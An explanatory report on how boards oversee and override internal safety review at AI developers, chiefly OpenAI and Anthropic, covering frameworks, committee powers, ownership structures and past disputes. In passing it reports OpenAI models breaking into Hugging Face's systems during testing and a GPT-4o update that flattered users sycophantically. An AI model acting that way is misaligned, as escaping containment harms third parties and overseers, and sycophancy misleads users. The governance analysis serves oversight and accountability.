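# Board oversight of safety review at AI developers and the recording of reasons for overrides

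## What is safety review at an AI developer, and what counts as overriding it?

Safety review at an AI developer is the internal process in which staff test a model, judge the results against limits the company has set, and advise whether to proceed. These limits are usually set out in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what safeguards they trigger and sometimes who decides. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR.

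Safety reviewers advise the people who make the decisions. An override is a decision by an executive or a board of directors that departs from the reviewers' advice or findings, in either direction. The central question is whether anything requires those who override safety review to record, at the time, what the reviewers advised, what they themselves chose instead, and why. If nothing does, the next question is whether such a requirement would improve decisions or only produce more careful paperwork.

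### Who runs a company

Stockholders own a corporation but do not manage it, as a corporate law text on Open Casebook explains. They normally elect a board of directors, a small group that holds authority over the company collectively and acts by vote. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the business is managed "by or under the direction of" the board. In practice, it is mostly managed under the board's direction, since directors typically meet a few times a year and have other occupations. The officers, such as the chief executive, finance chief and general counsel, work at the company full time and make its daily decisions. An officer can also be a director, as chief executives commonly are. An independent director holds no executive post and has no significant financial or personal tie to the company or its managers, though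 the exact test varies.

Boards have to supervise a company's work rather than do it themselves. *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory article on Delaware's corporate law website, describes directors as people who must constantly make decisions and rely on subordinates, and who choose and dismiss the top executives. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or suitably chosen experts, though *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read those reports critically. The law firm Skadden gives boards similar advice. In *AI Safety*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues tell directors to ask management whether anyone tested an AI tool for safety before deployment, but don't suggest that directors test it themselves. An AI developer's board therefore learns about a dangerous model mainly through documents that other people wrote, and may not find out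 about risks those documents omit.

A board can delegate a subject such as audit or executive pay to a committee of its members. Delaware law allows such a committee to have a single member and to exercise nearly all of the board's powers or very few, depending on the resolution or bylaws. So readers can't tell from the existence of a board safety committee whether it can halt a release or only has a right to be briefed. OpenAI, for instance, announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as an independent oversight committee that company leaders would brief on safety evaluations for major releases.

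Two less common arrangements also matter at AI developers. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its founding document. This lets directors give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. A nonprofit parent is an organisation that has no stockholders, cannot pay out profits to owners, and controls a for-profit company, usually through the right to choose that company's directors. OpenAI has been a PBC under nonprofit control since October 2025. Because this structure has two boards, a claim that "the board knew" needs to specify which one.

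### One model's passage through review

Suppose a model in development has become markedly better at biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in enough detail to trace how that model would be reviewed.

Testers first run automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed beforehand that suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. For biology, the level called High means that the model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could extract, and they treat even that result as a lower bound. Their findings go into a Capabilities Report.

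An internal group then compares the findings with the framework's limits. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a cross-functional group of company leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. This step involves judgement as well as scores. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that after several days of evaluations, along with expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model named Astra. Because such a finding leaves the question open, two competent people could honestly disagree about it, which is part of why an override is hard to judge afterwards.

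If the model has crossed the threshold, staff prepare a second document, a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release.

An executive then decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership may also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Finally, a board committee can see the process and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In this sequence, the directors become involved after the executive has decided, unless someone brings the matter to them sooner. If the model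 is already public by then, reversing the decision means withdrawing a product that people are using.

Other companies' decision chains are harder to reconstruct. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. They scored published commitments, so some of these companies may have firmer rules internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that nine of the twelve policies it covers set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. If a company has set no conditions for halting, its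 executives have less of a fixed limit to override, although they can still reject their reviewers' advice.

Safety review can inform decisions about further training and use inside the company, as well as public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which the model runs in sandboxes (environments cut off from outside systems); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The early decisions can be important because a capable model with access to a company's own systems can do damage before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while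 it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. A duty to record overrides that covered only launches would miss any override of a decision like this one, which concerned only training.

### Four ways to depart from the advice

Return to the biology model, and suppose the reviewers advise against release because the safeguards are too weak.

The clearest override is when the chief executive releases a system against the safety advisers' advice. In a milder case, the advisers attach three conditions and the executive accepts only two, so the release overrides their advice on the third. It is harder to classify a decision the executive makes before the advisers have reported. Strictly, this is not an override because there is no advice to depart from, but the effect on the public could be the same. Any definition that depends on written advice therefore gives people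 a reason to act before the advice exists.

Sometimes the board learns of the executive's decision and either approves it or does nothing. Approval normally leaves a recorded vote, but inaction may leave only a note that the directors received a briefing. Either way, the directors share responsibility for the decision if the briefing included the reviewers' objection. If it did not, they have not tolerated an override, because they did not know the reviewers had objected.

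A board can also stop a release that executives wanted. If the safety reviewers had opposed the release, the board is following their advice and overruling only the executives. If the reviewers had cleared it, the board is overriding safety review in favor of more caution.

In the remaining case, the company changes or waives its rule before anyone has to break it. Reviewers then apply the new limit and truthfully report that the model falls within it, and the executive follows their advice. No override is visible, because every document in the file records agreement. If there was a disagreement, it happened while somebody was redrafting the policy, perhaps months earlier and with no particular model under discussion.

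OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how hard such changes are to interpret from outside. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model presenting more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Any such loosening requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also dropped the label "medium" because, it said, the level had played no operational part. It stopped re-running capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, a method it now called flawed, and chose to assess each safeguard separately instead.

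The old and new limits therefore use different scales. Fortune reported that safety experts were split over the update, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the measurement improved while the commitment weakened. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

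The timing of a rewrite is one clue to its purpose. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards of a matching standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached the threshold. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening, and its pause in training is consistent with that account. But a company has an obvious interest in where a new limit falls when one of its models may be crossing the old one. Anyone checking OpenAI's account would need to compare the old text, the new text and the reasons for the changes.

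Overrides towards more risk also deserve more worry than overrides towards caution. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and one of its criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. If an executive wrongly releases a model capable of such harm, outsiders bear much of the loss, and a later change of mind may not help them. If a board wrongly delays one, the company loses revenue and its users wait, but the board can usually reconsider the following month. An override towards caution can still be a mistake, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Executives frustrated by a cautious board have the standing to demand an explanation, but reviewers frustrated by an executive who takes the riskier course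 work for the company that executive runs.

### Minutes, reasons and publication

A company can record a decision without recording the reasons for it, and it can record the reasons without making them public. Discussions of board accountability often fail to distinguish these three practices.

The Delaware Code requires one of a corporation's officers to keep minutes of the "proceedings" of directors' meetings, but the provision does not mention reasons. A minute might read "management briefed the committee on the model's safety evaluations, and discussion followed", without any explanation. Directors may also act without meeting if they all consent in writing, and the company then files the consents with the minutes. The requirement to record proceedings does not cover a chief executive who overrides the reviewers without a board meeting.

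Recording reasons means writing down why the decision-makers chose as they did. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its advisory group and the group's "decision and reasoning", but this commitment does not cover the reasoning of an executive who rejects the group's advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so some staff could compare the advice with what the company then did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to recording the reasons for an override. Under it, the company documents why a model's risks are acceptable, "as informed by" the advisory group's recommendations, but this record need not disclose that the advisers recommended a different outcome.

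Companies sometimes publish their recorded reasons selectively. OpenAI promises to release its reasoning for major deployments, with any redactions or summaries needed to protect safety or intellectual property. It also promises to log material changes to its governance framework publicly, with justifications, within 30 days, which is directly relevant to the problem of companies quietly changing their rules. A company could keep both promises without ever revealing that its reviewers had objected to a release.

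An override record is narrower than any of these documents. It contains what the reviewers advised, what the executive or board decided instead, who made the decision, and why. Its author writes it when the decision is made, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The record can remain confidential. Deciding whether it should exist is separate from deciding whether directors, regulators, stockholders or the public should be able to read it.

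## What power do boards have over safety review at the leading developers?

A corporate board can stop the release of a model without any special rule, because directors have authority over the whole business. They can tell the chief executive to withhold a model and can replace a chief executive who refuses. AI developers differ in who chooses the directors, whether a release requires their approval, and how much of the reviewers' advice they see.

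OpenAI and Anthropic have both added unusual structures to this general authority. OpenAI has promised two state governments that one board committee will have specific powers over safety. Anthropic has given a group of outside trustees the power to choose most of its directors, but has said much less about which safety decisions those directors must approve.

### OpenAI's committee and its power to halt a release

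At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on a model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The directors above them get their powers largely from the October 2025 restructuring agreements.

OpenAI first proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI then changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC). The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. California's version is a signed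 contract that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court has jurisdiction over it.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, not to the public benefit corporation. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It can therefore overrule both the reviewers who cleared a model and the executive who approved it.

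The memorandum also requires the foundation and the PBC to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This provision is harder to interpret. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, which lets a release go ahead without the directors deciding anything. If every major release needs the committee's approval, the chief executive's decision has no effect until the committee agrees, and each release produces a committee decision that someone can later look up.

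The memorandum links the approval right to the committee's job of overseeing and reviewing safety "processes and practices" in model development and deployment. That could cover each release or only the procedures that govern releases. The contract would probably settle the question. OpenAI had to give it to the California attorney general but has not made its terms public, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The campaign is not neutral, since it regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but its report checks each term separately and credits OpenAI where it finds compliance. The campaign also complains that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, and wants OpenAI to release the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

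Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs the SSC, testified in 2026 that the committee had sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review". This suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, which is closer to an approval right than to a power held in reserve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, gives the chief executive the final decision. It dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't reflect the SSC's place in the foundation or its agreed power to halt a release. OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not revised it by early September 2026. For at least ten months, OpenAI therefore had both this policy and an agreement that gave the committee some kind of approval right. Until OpenAI revises the framework to match the agreement,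 employees can't tell from the policy who has the last word on a release.

The halt power may also be narrow, because the memorandum refers to halting the "release" of models. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, and "mitigation measures" might include pausing a training run or restricting use by employees, but the memorandum mentions neither. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier containment failures.

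### The rule that only the mission counts

A PBC's directors usually balance different interests, but the founding document of OpenAI's PBC must require them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain calls this requirement the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

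Directors may decide either way under the rule, as long as they act on permitted reasons. Two directors might both vote to release a model, one because she thinks a less careful rival will otherwise set the standard for the industry, and the other because he is worried about the quarter's revenue. The first can defend her vote as serving the mission, but the second has broken the rule. Nobody can tell the votes apart without knowing the reasons, which the memorandum does not require directors to write down.

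It is also unclear whether the rule applies to officers and employees. Its text mentions only the PBC's board and the members of the SSC, even though the chief executive or a delegate decides on releases. Sam Altman is both chief executive and a director, so the rule clearly binds him when he votes at a board meeting, but less clearly when he approves a release as chief executive. Not For Private Gain treats the duty as owed by the whole PBC, and lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. That conclusion seems too hasty to merit much weight, since an incident can result from poor judgement by people who were thinking only about the mission.

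### What OpenAI's directors learn, and from whom

The SSC's chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He receives all the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights are broad, but they depend on what executives choose to send the PBC's board. If executives do not tell that board that the SAG advised against a release, the memorandum gives the chair no separate right to be told. The *Preparedness Framework* lets a board committee look into the review process, so the SSC could presumably ask for the SAG's recommendation, but it would need to know when to ask.

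A committee with its own staff could check routinely, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those the campaign could identify worked on grants and general operations. The foundation also had no chief executive as of early September. PBC employees may support the committee's work, but the committee would then depend on people who report to the executives it oversees.

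The memorandum requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the personnel and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. So if the SSC does lack staff, the foundation's directors have probably not insisted on getting them.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not think the foundation needs such staff. When a lawyer asked him at the 2026 *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research, he may still think the foundation has an oversight role. Not For Private Gain found his answer worrying, with some justification, because the agreements make safety oversight one of the foundation's main functions.

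### Two boards with mostly the same members

On paper, the foundation has firm control over who runs the company. It alone can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain's *November Update* pointed out that this right is "non-exclusive", meaning that others can remove directors too.

At the start of September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so when the foundation's board reviews something the PBC's board has approved, most of its members are reviewing their own decision. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals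 did. But she says of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Separate boards would not remove the financial interest entirely. The foundation owns 26% of the PBC, a stake that Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion, and its charitable budget depends on the stake's value. A halted release could therefore cost the foundation money too.

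The agreements reduce the overlap slightly. They required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain reported in early September that OpenAI had not yet named one. A few days later Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), announced that he was joining the foundation's board and the SSC. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

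The two states worded this commitment slightly differently. Delaware's announcement calls for at least two foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies that. The California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair (NFP is its abbreviation for the nonprofit). "Current" more naturally means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. If it instead means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a new appointment would not count, and an existing director would have to leave the PBC's board.

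Christiano's views on AI risk make him an unusual choice for a corporate board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of AI developers permanently losing control of their systems at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, figures he called subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". As a member of the SSC, he is likely to press executives hard. But outsiders cannot easily apply his test to the committee itself, because OpenAI has published so little about how the committee uses its powers.

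The foundation's board may also be able to change those powers. Under the memorandum, the SSC "will continue to have" authority to halt releases, so abolishing that authority would break the agreement. But the foundation must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that some changes are possible. The memorandum does not give California a veto over these changes.

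The attorneys general can also monitor the company in other ways. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with California's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require similar meetings with the SSC. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September 2026, but Not For Private Gain expected the first soon because the restructuring closed in late October 2025. The campaign wants the PBC to disclose in the report when the SSC delayed or halted a model, what resources the committee has, and how the company informed it about incidents. The memorandum does not require any of these details.

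OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The foundation keeps its control for as long as it holds a special class of stock, called Class N. The SSC's approval right depends on the separate contract between the foundation and the PBC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both will survive a public offering.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and stockholders

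Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company has five classes of stock, and only some of them carry the right to choose directors.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share; 49.9% of the total on general matters |
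| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | No ordinary vote |

The Class F share keeps its majority of the vote on general matters even if Anthropic issues more Class A stock. Each remaining co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority of them decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats even if every public investor votes against them. The trust fills the other four.

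The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, exists to keep part of this power away from people who profit from the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the Class T stock when it closed an earlier funding round and gradually gave the trust the right to elect directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

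Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees. This could mean the trustees understand the mission well, or that they are less independent than they look.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It has to work through the board. If the trustees thought Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could try to persuade the four directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors, and the new ones could outvote the other three and order him to stop. This might work well in a long disagreement about the company's direction, but it would be a slow way to stop one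 model, and the trustees would first have to find out that reviewers had objected.

thezvi, a newsletter that went through the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. These readings are compatible, since founders and employees acting together might be able to make changes that public investors could not. The trust's hold on the board would be weakest in a dispute where most of the company wanted to go ahead. The newsletter also describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

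If most of the founders leave, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing. The newsletter predicts that the trust would then effectively run the company.

### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or overseen large organisations, and drug companies have long had to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. Neither member has a background in AI research, unlike Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI. It is not clear from the committee's name and membership whether it can stop a release.

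Anthropic's board has other close ties to management. Its chair, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Because the trust controls a majority of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some independence requirements. It uses the exemption to place her on the nominations and corporate governance committee. Most directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

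Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier told him he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, addresses the question more directly. According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, under version 3.0 the results of risk review go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for final approval. The approved risk reports, and the feedback behind them, then go to the board and the LTBT. This is a secondhand account from a minor outlet, so the details deserve some caution.

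If the account is accurate, Anthropic's directors and trustees see what reviewers thought as well as what the executives concluded. That is more than California's memorandum guarantees to OpenAI's SSC. A director could compare the feedback with the approved report and notice that the executives had rejected some of the advice. But the directors receive them after the executives have approved the report, and would have to step in to change the outcome. The policy is also voluntary.

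Anthropic's directors are also allowed to consider more factors than OpenAI's. They follow the ordinary PBC balance, with no separate rule for safety, and the company's public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it might delay or give up opportunities for its mission. Delay could be expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. An Anthropic director can legitimately treat those commitments as a reason to release a model on time, while an OpenAI director making the same decision is supposed to ignore such commitments.

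### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of these four developers has a foundation or trust above the board to protect a safety mission. Their directors have the general authority to stop a release, and whether they would use it depends partly on who can vote them out.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, and SpaceX's 2026 stock offering concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Directors who depend on a chief executive for their seats have a reason not to overrule him. Anthropic's founders also hold a voting majority, but seven people share it and it doesn't extend to four of the board's seats.

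Meta's history suggests that ordinary stockholders have trouble pressing a company on safety. Activist investors tried for years to raise social issues, including child safety, at its annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety. That dispute was about products already in use, where the harm had time to become visible. Investors would have less evidence about an internal disagreement over an unreleased model.

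Stelling and colleagues found that published frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say, so the frameworks are a limited guide to what boards can do. The two companies with the most elaborate structures, Anthropic and OpenAI, have issued new documents since that December 2025 study. Anthropic's policy now reportedly names two people who give final approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is less specific in some respects than its older *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain found that it leaves out the provision making the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The new framework also applies largely to models deployed externally, while the older one covers internal use too.

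### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The SAG, a group of company leaders | Internal risk reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the SSC also has an approval right of uncertain scope | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer reportedly approve risk reports; the prospectus does not make clear who decides on a release |
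| Who can reverse the decision | The SSC, which can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's thresholds, and the board | The board, under its general authority |
| What directors receive | The SSC's chair receives what the PBC's board receives, with no guaranteed access to the SAG's advice | Reportedly, approved risk reports and the reviewers' feedback, which also go to the trust |
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors | The trust elects four, and the founders can elect three |
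| What directors may weigh on safety | Only the mission | Stockholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Overlap with management or the business | Many directors sit on both boards | The president chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee |

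## What happened when reviewers and decision-makers disagreed?

Much of the public evidence about these disagreements concerns OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, sued the company, claiming that it had improperly turned itself into a for-profit business. Several current and former OpenAI leaders testified under oath at the trial, *Musk v. Altman*, in spring 2026. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than anonymous remarks to a reporter, but some of the witnesses had fallen out with Sam Altman, and Musk runs a competing developer, xAI. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle which witnesses were right about safety approvals.

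### GPT-4, ChatGPT and the joint safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint review group called the Deployment Safety Board. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. New models and features were supposed to get the group's approval before release.

That winter, Altman told the directors that the group had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In Hagey's telling, Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and later learned that the group had approved only one.

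The reviewers may have objected to the other two features, or they may not have finished reviewing them. Only an objection would make this a disagreement that somebody overrode. Altman may also have been mistaken. Either way, if Toner had taken his word, the directors would still have believed that all three features had passed review. She could check only because there was evidence of the approvals apart from what he said.

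In a second episode, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved the model, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress. Microsoft first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting in which no executive had mentioned it.

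As far as is publicly known, the reviewers had not yet given any advice about the India test when Microsoft acted, so there was no advice to override.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described a third episode under oath. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a rival AI company. Altman faced general questions about his honesty at the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer said business associates had called Altman a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." That answer doesn't address Murati's claim. A short written note from the lawyers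 would have shown whether they had cleared the model, and Murati would not have had to depend on Altman's account.

The directors also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on a podcast that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", Silicon UK reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

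Two directors who later joined OpenAI's board replied that the company had built ChatGPT on an existing model and released it as a research project. This is a reasonable argument that the launch did not look momentous at the time, but it does not contradict Toner's complaint that the directors had no chance to judge for themselves.

### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was chief executive again four days later. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, though Sutskever initially stayed at the company.

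A few weeks after the board removed Altman, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the cause was a lack of trust, according to Fortune (2023). She rejected the common description of the episode as a fight over AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that the decision to remove him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Altman rejoined the board that month.

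The finding can be reconciled with the earlier episodes. A director who learns that the chief executive has misreported a safety approval may stop trusting him without thinking that the product is dangerous. Toner later cited the ChatGPT launch as an example of why she and her colleagues voted to dismiss Altman, and said the board felt it had no effective oversight of the company. Doubts about the accuracy of what directors heard about safety review probably contributed to their loss of trust. But none of these accounts describes reviewers advising against a release and directors dismissing Altman for ignoring them, so they do not show the board enforcing a safety finding.

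The directors had trouble explaining their own decision too. Murati had similar complaints about Altman, testifying that he told different people opposite things. She still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reported. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman had to go.

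A written account with dates and documents might have convinced someone in Murati's position, but it might have done little to persuade investors, or employees whose shares depended on the company's survival. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but they could not make the decision last.

### Two releases of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024. That release and one of the many later updates both led to complaints about how the company had treated its testers.

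Before the first release, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt they had to rush through a new testing protocol designed to prevent catastrophic harm, so that the company could meet a launch date its leaders had set. Sun Journal reported that three people described this anonymously and said they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The company replied that it "didn't cut corners".

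Both accounts could be true. Staff can complete every required test in a hurry and still doubt that they had time to notice anything unexpected. Nobody in this account recommended against the launch, so the decision to launch was not strictly an override. But reviewers who know the launch date before they start may find it harder to recommend a delay, and nobody could tell from their eventual approval whether this had happened.

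OpenAI described the second case itself in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, though, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

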